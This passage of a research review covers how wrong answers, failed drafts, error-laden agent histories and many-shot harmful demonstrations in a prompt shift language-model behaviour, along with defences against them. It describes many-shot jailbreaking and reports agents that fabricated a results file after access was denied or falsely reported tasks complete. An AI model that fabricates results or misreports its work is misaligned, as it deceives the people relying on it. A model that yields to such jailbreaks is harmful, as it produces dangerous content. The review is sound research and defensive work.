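*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that training on incorrect reasoning helped models with tasks outside the training domain. It attributes this partly to mistakes being more varied than correct solutions, which tend to follow a few patterns. Training changes the model's weights, so this result doesn't predict what the same mistakes would do in a prompt.

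### Harmful requests answered by refusals

A prompt can also pair a harmful request with a refusal. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) put one or two such pairs at the start of a conversation to protect models from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. They compared this with an instruction reminding the model to be safe. The figures below show how often an attack succeeded when another model kept rewriting a harmful request until the request worked or the tries ran out.

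| Model | No defence | Safety reminder | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 59% | 50% | 51% | 48% |
| Qwen-7B | 43% | 34% | 14% | 12% |
| Llama-2-7B | 26% | 25% | 16% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 16% | 8% | 2% |

Two refusals did better than the reminder for every model, but they barely protected Vicuna. Against a different attack, which added a string of characters to the request, the refusals cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 60% to 4%. When attackers could optimise that string with the refusals in place, the average success rate for three models fell only from 65% to 40%.

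Wei and colleagues explain the effect by treating the model as a mixture of a safe and a harmful way of responding. Each refusal in the context is evidence for the safe way. If the safe way is five times as likely as the harmful way to produce a refusal, each refusal divides the odds of the harmful way by five. Starting from GPT-4's 20%, this would give about 5% after one refusal and 1% after two, not far from the measured 8% and 2%. Vicuna's much smaller change shows that the strength of this evidence depends on the model and the attack.

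These demonstrations pair a bad request with a refusal. Copying the answer and learning from it both lead to a refusal, so the model doesn't have to treat any part of the example as something to avoid. The experiment therefore supports showing a model what to do in a bad situation, but provides little evidence about the effect of showing it bad outputs.

The main risk is that the model will refuse too much. Two example refusals barely changed the scores of Vicuna and GPT-4 on two general benchmarks, but neither benchmark focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested a range of defences on such requests and found that how often models refused needlessly depended on both the defence and the model. Safety reminders, for example, gave highly variable results.

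### What the successes have in common

Wrong answers helped most clearly in the studies by Alazraki and colleagues and by Gao and Das, where the prompt gave a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the model could find the fault by comparing them. Most prompts in which wrong answers did harm lacked this direct comparison.

The successful prompts also labelled the wrong answers clearly. Without labels, the prompt gives a model no reason to avoid the mistakes it contains, and swapped labels greatly lowered GPT-J's accuracy in experiments by Halawi and colleagues. In *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, Li, Wang and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 write five examples for itself before it solved a maths problem. They inspected 20 right and 20 wrong final answers, and found that all five examples were correct for 13 of the right answers but only 2 of the wrong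 ones. Hard problems may have caused both kinds of error, so this doesn't prove that the bad examples caused the wrong answers. A model's own failed drafts can also mislead it even when the prompt labels them as failures.

Gao and Das used prompts with one wrong answer, and Alazraki and colleagues used prompts with eight, so their results can't be extended to prompts with dozens. The tasks with the clearest gains also had answers that software could check, which makes it easy to label examples correctly and to tell whether they helped.

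Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may already find and reject many wrong answers themselves, so a wrong answer in the prompt could help them less. Easy tasks also leave little room for improvement, as GPT-4's scores on GSM8K showed.

Copying is also less of a risk with maths problems than it would be for the shop. The wrong total from one problem rarely fits the next, so even a model prone to copying will usually have no reason to repeat it, whereas "We apologise for any inconvenience" fits almost every complaint. None of these experiments measured whether a labelled bad answer makes its own wording more likely. To find out, the shop would need to count stock apologies with and without the bad reply in the prompt, keeping the good reply in both versions.

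## Mistakes in the model's own history

Researchers chose and labelled the wrong answers in those experiments. In a long chat or an agent's task, bad examples build up because the model's mistakes stay in the context. If the shop's bot miscalculates a refund in its second reply, the chat then contains a customer's message followed by a wrong answer, the same format as a demonstration. Usually nothing marks the answer as wrong, since nobody has noticed the mistake. The model may also still be working on the same problem, so the wrong answer is easy to reuse.

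### Past errors and the error rate

Models often get worse as a task goes on, but this doesn't prove that old mistakes cause new ones. Long contexts are harder to process, and even a small error rate makes a mistake likely over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separated these causes with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn gives a word, and the model adds the word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model changes the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong.

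Accuracy on single turns still fell over time. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the past answers were right, accuracy was lower than at the start, which shows that a long context alone lowers it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Word-for-word copying probably doesn't cause this effect, because the total the model has to give changes from turn to turn.

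Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Those with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the error rate in the history rose. One possible reason is that larger models are better at predicting how a text will continue, and a history full of arithmetic mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

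The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They didn't refer back to those answers in their reasoning, and the context left out the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn was closer to a fresh start. Their training, which rewarded right answers, may also have helped. Asking models without this training to write out their steps didn't remove the effect.

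Telling models to recheck the previous total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Keeping only the latest few turns in the context worked better. That method suits a running-total task, though, because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns.

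Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). These figures are rough, because people can disagree about whether a step in such a task was a mistake.

Hard tasks cause more errors and end in failure more often, so a link between errors and failure doesn't show that one causes the other. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) addressed this by inserting failed actions into ALFWorld histories, or deleting them, while keeping the household in the same state. In two of its comparisons, success was 4.7 and 4.3 points lower than with the unmodified history.

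Earlier answers affect later ones even when they aren't mistakes. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put a "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn, for example in reply to "Is chess a sport?", and measured how this changed its answer to a different question about chess. In all 22 open models tested, removing a single direction from the activations left at most 17% of the effect.

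A push along this direction sometimes moved the second answer the opposite way. This happened for 0 to 21% of questions in three models without instruction training, and for 14 to 49% in their instruction-trained versions. The models therefore keep a consistent trace of their own answers, but instruction training changes how that trace affects the next answer.

### Failed drafts of the same problem

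A model's past attempts may do more harm when it retries the same problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave models one or two failed draft solutions to a problem and told them to check each draft step by step, judge it, and then write a correct solution. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition maths problems, two knowledge tests, one code reasoning test and a number puzzle. The drafts came from the three strongest open models on each task, so a model might be given its own failed attempt or another model's.

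The table shows some of the results for AIME 2024, an American maths competition for school students:

| Model | No draft | One failed draft | Two failed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |

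Across the tasks, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points, and for some models by much more. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on AIME 2024, but one failed draft lowered it by about 6 points on each of the two sets of 2025 problems. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and the Gemini models only on maths, so the results for the other tasks come entirely from open models.

All these figures are for hard problems. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that the models supplying the drafts solved some of the time but not always, which left 10 of the 30 in AIME 2024. GPT-OSS-20B scored 72.7% on the full set without drafts. If failed drafts did no harm on the other 20 problems, its score would fall by about 11 points over the whole set, instead of the 34 points it fell on those 10.

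Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, so the extra length of the prompt can't explain the harm. For GPT-OSS-20B, the instruction to check the draft explains some of the harm. On one set of 2025 maths problems, this model scored 58.6% with no draft, 20.5% with a failed draft and the instruction, and 42.3% with the same draft without the instruction. The instruction sometimes helped other models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 27.1% with it and 18.8% without it.

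These results seem to conflict with the finding that reasoning removed self-conditioning, especially since both studies tested Qwen3 reasoning models. In the running-total task, however, the models could ignore their old answers, and apparently did, whereas Cheng and colleagues pointed the models to the failed attempt. Competition problems are also harder to solve from scratch than a sum.

In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, the models reused the structure of the drafts. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the tree edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one tree into another. For example, changing (12 − 5) × 3 + 2 into (12 − 5) × 3 − 2 takes one edit. The models' solutions were closer to a failed draft when they had seen it than when they hadn't. The prompt had allowed them to reuse sound ideas from the draft,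 but removing this permission hardly changed the result.

### Drafts labelled as wrong

The models might simply have failed to notice that the drafts were wrong. To test this, Cheng and colleagues wrote a prompt that stated several times, in capitals, that the draft's final answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. They gave it to six open models. These are the results for AIME 2024:

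| Model | No draft | Failed draft to check | Failed draft labelled as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5% | 53.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 30.6% | 41.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

The label reduced the harm in four models, made no difference to GPT-OSS-20B, and made GPT-OSS-120B much worse. Across all eight tasks, models did worse with the labelled draft than with no draft in 42 of 48 combinations of model and task. Five of the six exceptions came from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. No model gained on the science questions, which were also multiple-choice, so the advantage of ruling out one option may not be enough to explain the MMLU-Redux results.

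This is strong evidence that a bad example can still do harm even when it is labelled as wrong. In the work by Alazraki and colleagues and by Gao and Das, the labelled wrong answers that helped came with right answers to the same questions, but a failed draft has no right answer beside it to show where it went wrong.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at only the runs in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. In these runs on AIME 2024, Nemotron-32B scored 93.3%, higher than with no draft, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5%, far below its 51.9% without one. A model that spots the error is probably doing well on that problem, so selecting these runs favours good results, which makes GPT-OSS-20B's low score striking.

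An error in the text a model is continuing doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) put an error into one step of a model's correct step-by-step solutions and had the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without correcting it in 45%, and reached a wrong answer because of it in 28%. The model had already solved these problems, whereas Cheng and colleagues chose problems on which strong models often failed.

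### Starting again or cleaning the draft

Many systems ask a model to improve its last answer several times. When GPT-OSS-20B did this, its accuracy gradually fell. Taking the most common answer from several separate attempts made it steadily more accurate. Gumaan's small models often repeated failed tool calls word for word. Gumaan argues that successive attempts in one history aren't independent, so extra attempts help only if the software makes them differ.

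Cleaning the draft before the model uses it helped in many cases. In one method, the model first outlined a strategy without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that seemed correct and useful. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on the science questions from 16.9% to 43.7%, close to the 47.0% it scored without a draft. The method at least doubles the compute needed to run the model, and it depends on the model's ability to judge the draft.

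Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error. When given a failed draft, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but its score on AIME 2025 rose by only 2 points. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts. Building on earlier text helps when the text is right, so training a model to ignore failed attempts can reduce that benefit.

### One mistake repeated over several turns

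Users may also leave the same mistake uncorrected several times. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten tasks, including maths, coding and open questions. The user asked the same question up to ten times in one conversation and never objected, though the assistant's earlier turns all contained the same wrong answer.

On 43 problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37% after earlier mistakes by the assistant, and by 39% when the user suggested the wrong answer instead. In three small models, accuracy across six multiple-choice tests fell by 10 to 42% after one past mistake and by 24 to 62% after five.

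Nam and colleagues then checked how often a model's wrong answers matched the one they had planted. They used science questions with four options and picked the planted answer at random from the three wrong ones. If the models' errors had been unrelated to it, about a third would have matched. The actual shares were much higher:

| Model | After 2 repeats | After 5 repeats | After 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
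| Gemma-2-2B | 45% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 72% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 90% | 94% |

A model's performance on a question without the planted answer was only weakly related to its performance with the planted answer. A model that could answer correctly on its own might therefore still repeat the wrong answer. However, ten identical exchanges also demonstrate giving the same reply to the same question. The models gave fewer distinct answers after correct examples too, so the experiment shows a tendency to repeat earlier answers, whether right or wrong. Mistakes in a real chat vary more and may have a weaker effect.

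A model's earlier replies also affect its style. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered open questions from real users 50 times each and gave an average of 49 different replies. With five copies of one of its own replies already in the conversation, it gave only 8. A stock apology could spread through the shop's chats in the same way, though probably more slowly, because customers rarely ask the same question five times.

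Training can make models more resistant to mistakes in their context. Nam and colleagues trained three small models on multiple-choice questions with wrong answers planted in the context, and rewarded correct answers. When the context contained past mistakes by the assistant, these models were 43% more accurate on average than models trained the same way without planted errors. When the mistakes were the user's, they were 60% more accurate.

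The gains varied widely. On the science questions, Gemma-2-2B scored 4% after ordinary training, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it kept following the planted answer. Training with planted errors raised its score to 34%. Qwen3-4B's average score on logical reasoning tests did not improve.

This training didn't reliably help models correct mistakes they had made themselves. Nam and colleagues point out that such mistakes often come from problems the model can't solve. Ignoring a planted error only restores a model's usual ability, which isn't enough for those problems.

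### When a clean history hides a real error

The experiments so far suggest removing mistakes from the history, but an agent's mistakes can have effects outside the text that this doesn't undo. For example, if the shop's bot sends a replacement mug to the wrong address, deleting that step from its records doesn't change where the parcel went.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when an agent's history doesn't match the facts. They took 319 tasks in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, and stopped each one after the agent entered a wrong value. They then edited the history without correcting the grid, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries that were correct at the end.

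| History given to the model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error | 50.1% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Original plus a truthful note about the error and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Falsified, as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The falsified history lowered recovery by 6.4 points, even though it contained the correct value, as the truthful note did. If the model simply copied correct values, both should have helped. The model treating the falsified entry as finished, and so not returning to it, explains only some of the loss, because that entry accounted for 2.3 points and other entries for 4.1.

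Such disagreements also arise without any editing. The original agents declared the task finished in 1,074 runs, and in 393 of these the final grid contained a wrong value that the history recorded as successfully set.

In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, and varied both whether the change was really there and whether the history reported success or failure. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to complete the whole task:

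| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The models did better in both cases when the message was true. False failure messages also led to duplicated work. In tasks where the agent had already added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. The researchers repeated the experiment with six more models, and in six of the eight overall they found clear evidence that the message's effect depended on the state of the database.

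The truthful note contained the correct answer, so the improvement may not have come from pointing out the mistake. In a separate test, a note with only the correct value produced a gain of 11.7 points, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that flagged the wrong action and value without giving a replacement had no clear effect. Most of the gain was on the entry that the note named. The results therefore support giving an agent accurate information about a mistake, but don't show that knowing about the mistake helps on its own. The original histories also came from different models than the ones that continued them.

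### How the error reaches the model

Some agent developers keep failed actions in the context to give the model a record of what went wrong, while others clear old tool results to save space. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested several ways of presenting the same failed tool call to 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

An agent should repeat a failed call after a dropped connection, change the call if an argument was wrong, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. When the failed call and a temporary error were left in the history, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was correct. This contrasts with the copying in Gumaan's much smaller models, but the tasks differ, and nobody measured how likely the calls were before the failure.

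Woo and colleagues then added a note that described the failed call and its error and told the model what to do next. The position of this note could matter a great deal. The table shows how often Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after an error it couldn't fix:

| Presentation of the failure | Correct stops |
|---|---|
| Failed call and error left as they were | 95% |
| Both removed, with the note added to the user's earlier message | 2% |
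| Both kept, with the note in a new user turn | 100% |

Llama-3.1-8B had the same problem when the failed call was missing and the note was in the earlier message. Excluding these two models, the two ways of adding the note did about equally well on average. When the note came in a new turn, removing the failed call lowered accuracy by only 2 to 4 points overall. But the note repeated the call's name and arguments, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when the wording of the call disappears from the context.

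In records from real coding sessions, keeping the failed call and adding the note led one model to the right action in 56% of cases, compared with 51% when the call was removed. For another model, the figures were 58% and 46%. Only the second model's difference was statistically significant, and the records came from only six sessions.

Woo and colleagues also built a version that detects errors automatically, keeps the failed call and adds the note. On ToolMaze, a test with deliberate tool failures, it raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It gave the right advice for only 30% of those errors, so better detection could help more. It had no measurable effect on another test, Loud/Quiet.

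In a small trial, Qwen3-32B was working as a coding agent when a data service refused it access. The model invented the results file in three of six runs, but in none of the runs where a note clearly reported the failure and told it what to do. This shows that the model can follow advice about an error, but not that it learns from the error unaided.

### What to keep from a failed attempt

These findings are compatible because a record of failure can make the model more likely to repeat the same approach, but can also contain information the model needs about what has happened. A maths question already contains everything needed to solve it, so little is lost by starting again without the failed draft. But an agent may have no other evidence that an order has already gone out or that a database entry is wrong.

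The studies also used different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared a failed draft with no draft at all. Pakhomov and colleagues compared histories that kept the error with histories that misreported it, but did not test one that left the step out. Their truthful note could therefore have helped even if the error beside it still did some harm.

This suggests keeping the facts about a mistake and leaving out the faulty text where possible. If the shop's bot has promised a customer the wrong refund, its history should include what it promised, the correct amount and whether the money has been sent, but it doesn't need the faulty calculation. If the bot has only used a stock apology, the software can cut that sentence from the history, because nothing outside the chat depends on it.

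Gumaan's results give this approach some support. Short descriptions of failed calls reduced repetition, but they did not help the small agent finish more tasks. None of these studies compares a full record, a factual summary and a fresh start on tasks where the mistake has lasting effects.

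## How the number of bad examples changes behaviour

A context can contain anything from one failed draft to hundreds of bad demonstrations. Researchers often explain the effect of the number of examples as Bayesian inference, which means updating probabilities in light of evidence. A language model has learned from text by many kinds of speaker, and each example in the context is evidence about which kind is speaking now. Wei and colleagues reasoned this way about example refusals.

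This fits the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, post-training selects one character, the assistant, from the many a language model has learned to simulate. Bad demonstrations would then make the next reply more likely to come from a different character.

### Odds and evidence

The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability of one possibility divided by the probability of the other. Suppose the odds of a badly behaved speaker against a well-behaved one are 1 to 10,000 before any examples. These are the prior odds. Suppose also that a badly behaved speaker is twice as likely as a well-behaved one to produce each example. This factor of 2 is the likelihood ratio, and every example multiplies the odds by it:

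Odds after n examples = (1 / 10,000) × 2ⁿ

| Bad examples | Odds of a badly behaved speaker | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 to 1 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.003 to 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.1 to 1 | 9% |
| 14 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 18 | 26 to 1 | 96% |

Every example has the same strength, yet the first ten leave the badly behaved speaker unlikely and the next eight make it almost certain.

Behaviour that is already fairly likely needs far fewer examples. If the odds that the shop's bot uses stock apologies start at 1 to 5, three sample chats with such apologies are enough to raise the odds to 1.6 to 1.

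By the same arithmetic, safety training would have to lower the likelihood ratio to delay the point of even odds by many examples. Making the badly behaved speaker 100 times less likely at the start delays it by only six or seven examples, while lowering the ratio from 2 to 1.1 delays it from the 14th example to the 97th.

### Sudden shifts

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, looked for this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would make various statements. Before each question, they showed it up to 128 answers that fitted one of five personas, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning.

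With more examples, the probability of an answer that fitted the persona rose slowly at first, then quickly as it passed about 50%, then levelled off. The curve was similar when the examples mislabelled the sentiment of financial news, so the pattern isn't limited to personality.

Their equation for the logarithm of the odds is:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

- **b** is the logarithm of the prior odds.
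- **N** is the number of examples.
- **γ** is the strength of the evidence from the examples.
- **α** sets how quickly further examples lose force. At zero, they all count equally.
- **am** is the effect of steering, explained below.

The discount α greatly affects how many examples it takes to reach even odds. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000 (b = −9.21) and a likelihood ratio of 2 (γ = 0.69), it takes about 13 examples without steering or a discount. If α is 0.5, still without steering, it takes about 177.

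Steering means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs. Bigelow and colleagues found a direction for each persona by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from the average for a contrasting set. In the equation, m is the steering strength, and a converts it into log odds.

A moderate push changed the log odds by about the same amount however many examples the prompt contained. A push towards the persona therefore reduced the number of examples needed. In the invented case with a discount, a 3-nat push would lower that number from 177 to 80.

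The equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average behaviour at steering strengths the researchers hadn't used to fit it. Its predictions of how many examples would make the model switch to the persona correlated at 0.97 with the actual numbers. This suggests that examples and steering affect the same internal quantity, but the researchers inferred that quantity from the model's answers.

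Bigelow and colleagues found that steering directions computed from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than directions computed from single questions, after they made the directions the same length. This fits less neatly with the idea that examples simply move the activations further along the persona's direction, because prompts with more examples should then have been a good place to find that direction. They have no explanation for this result.

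A sudden change in behaviour could still come from evidence that accumulates gradually, because a steady rise in log odds produces an S-shaped curve in probability. A developer who sees no effect from ten bad examples in a prompt therefore can't assume that thirty will be harmless.

### Hundreds of harmful demonstrations

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence on large numbers of bad examples in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They tested how models respond to harmful requests after many unlabelled demonstrations of compliance with such requests. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), models usually still refused after a handful of demonstrations. With up to 256, harmful replies became much more common. The effect appeared in models from several companies.

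The growth followed a power law. In its simplest form, with n demonstrations:

−log P(harmful reply) = C × n^(−α)

C sets the starting point, and α sets how fast the effect grows. On a graph with logarithmic scales, they set the intercept and slope of a straight line. For example, if C is 16 and α is 0.5, the left side is 8 nats with 4 demonstrations, 4 nats with 16 and 1 nat with 256. The probability of that reply therefore rises from 0.03% to 1.8% and then to 37%.

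Performance on harmless tasks improved with more examples in the same way, and the attack often needed fewer harmful demonstrations to work on larger models. Both findings suggest that the attack uses models' ordinary ability to learn from context, which developers want to keep.

Training models to refuse such prompts only delayed the effect. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes the result as a higher intercept with an unchanged slope. If C doubled in the example above, it would take four times as many demonstrations to make a harmful reply as likely as before. Anthropic had more success with software that classified and modified prompts before they reached the model, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

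### Suppressed behaviour that returns

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, asked whether training removes a behaviour or only makes it less likely at the start. They derived a law from Bayes' theorem that keeps these possibilities apart. It predicts the probability that a model gives to the next example of a behaviour after n earlier ones:

P(next example) = [ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn)]

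- **ρ₊** is the prior probability of the behaviour, and **ρ₋** is the prior probability of the alternatives.
- **P₊** is the probability of an example if the model is carrying out the behaviour.
- **P₋** is the probability of the same example under the alternatives.
- **K** is the efficiency of learning, which sets how much evidence the model takes from each example.

The result is a weighted average of P₊ and P₋, and each bad example shifts the weight towards P₊. Suppose P₊ is 0.8, P₋ is 0.4, K is 1 and the prior odds are 1 to 10,000. The prediction starts at 40%, reaches 65% after 14 examples and approaches 80% as more are added. If training lowers only ρ₊, the curve rises later but levels off at the same height. If training lowers P₊, the curve levels off at a lower height.

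Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models that they trained from scratch on artificial text from five random processes, each with its own statistical patterns. Each process supplied an equal share of the data, and the law correctly recovered roughly equal priors. When they fitted the law to only the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an average error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for a power law.

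They then trained the models further on text from only one of the five processes, to suppress the other four. A small amount of this training greatly lowered the priors of the suppressed processes but only slightly changed the models' knowledge of them, so examples could bring them back. After enough training, examples no longer brought them back, though larger models needed more training for this.

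Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model to prefer one output over another. It changed the models' knowledge more, but also made them worse at the process it was meant to favour. All the laws fitted the results less well as DPO training went on.

In a test on real models, Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training, using a set of harmful requests and three sets of questions about undesirable personality traits. Instruction training lowered the fitted priors of the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples both versions shifted almost completely to these behaviours. The researchers conclude that the training changed how likely the behaviours were at the start, but not what the model could learn from context.

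This conclusion depends on the law being right. Arora and colleagues compared four laws across seven instruction-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Each law's average error was between 16.0% and 16.8%, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. A power law fitted about as well even though it has no term for a prior. They accept that their results are compatible with Bayesian inference but don't prove that the models perform it.

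### Later defences

Ackerman and Panickssery showed that training can also reduce the slope. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and ones where the model behaves properly after a series of bad demonstrations. They tested it on insults to the user and three sets of harmful questions, with 100 attempts for each condition. They used up to 48 demonstrations, or up to 28 for the third set of questions. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the reply inappropriate.

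| Demonstrated behaviour | No demonstrations | Four | Largest number | Largest number, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 2% | 42% | 96% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, set 1 | 5% | 4% | 44% | 2% |
| Harmful answers, set 2 | 1% | 6% | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful answers, set 3 | 1% | 3% | 21% | 4% |

Some bad behaviours take fewer examples to prime than others. Insults became dominant after very few examples, even though they were about as rare as harmful answers at the start. In Bayesian terms, each example of an insult may have been stronger evidence than each example of a harmful answer.

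Cleaning the user's input, without any further training, also reduced harmful answers to 1% or less, even when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence. It was much less effective against insults, which still appeared in 73% of replies by Claude's count. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that cleaning worked partly because such a small model couldn't make sense of the adapted prompts, so it may protect larger models less.

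Training did not appear to damage in-context learning on a test that required working out a rule from examples. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original. In ordinary long chats, however, Claude rated the original model's replies better in 53% of comparisons and the trained model's better in 22%.

The defence is untested on very long contexts because the model's context window was only 8,192 tokens. For the first set of harmful questions, more demonstrations still pushed the model towards harmful replies after training. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the model would start to fail at about 256 demonstrations, which would need four times as much text as fits in its context window.

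Commercial models improved little on one such test between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports that, after many harmful demonstrations, the model complied with requests for harmful advice about 25% of the time, almost exactly the same rate as Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. These rates are for the models alone, and Anthropic adds separate safeguards against the most serious misuse.

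Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that the model resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall, but does slightly worse when the system prompt contains harmful instructions or when someone else has supplied the opening words of its reply. A model can therefore improve against misuse in general without improving against every way of using the context to change its behaviour.

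### Good examples among the bad

Prompts often contain good examples as well as bad ones. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) varied the number of each. The good examples were helpful answers to harmless questions, and the bad ones were helpful answers to harmful questions. They then gave four models 1,404 new harmful requests and counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance.

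In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples when the total number of examples was fixed at anything from 4 to 128. The two sorts of example would have had the same effect if these models had only learned that the assistant complies with requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, compliance stayed low.

Dai and Patel then kept the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones:

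| Model | Effect of more harmless examples on harmful compliance | Fitted coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Lowered it | −0.201 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lowered it | −0.178 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | No clear effect | −0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Raised it slightly | +0.032 |

The coefficient is the change in the log odds of compliance per unit of log(number of harmless examples + 1). Going from none to 32 harmless examples would therefore roughly halve the odds of compliance in Gemma and Llama. The harmless examples came before the harmful ones, so they didn't work by pushing the harmful ones further back in the context.

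On the Bayesian account, an example has no effect if both kinds of speaker are equally likely to produce it. One might expect helpful answers to everyday questions to meet this condition, and OLMo's result fits. Dai and Patel suggest that Llama and Gemma treat the same answers as evidence of a helpful and harmless assistant. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the models' replies and didn't check the activations for such a character.

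The effect of the examples can depend on the model's stage of training. An earlier version of OLMo, trained on sample replies but not yet on preferences, complied with harmful requests more often when the context contained more harmless examples. This effect disappeared after preference training with DPO.

These results suggest that the shop could offset some of the chats that contain stock apologies by adding chats without them. How well this works will depend on the model, and removing the bad chats is safer.

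### Order and drift

If each example is independent evidence about the speaker, the same examples should have the same effect in any order. Dai and Patel tested this with 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples. In the three susceptible models, compliance was about 13 to 35 percentage points higher when the harmful examples came last than when they came first. Recent examples evidently have more effect, and neither Arora's law nor the equation from Bigelow and colleagues accounts for this.

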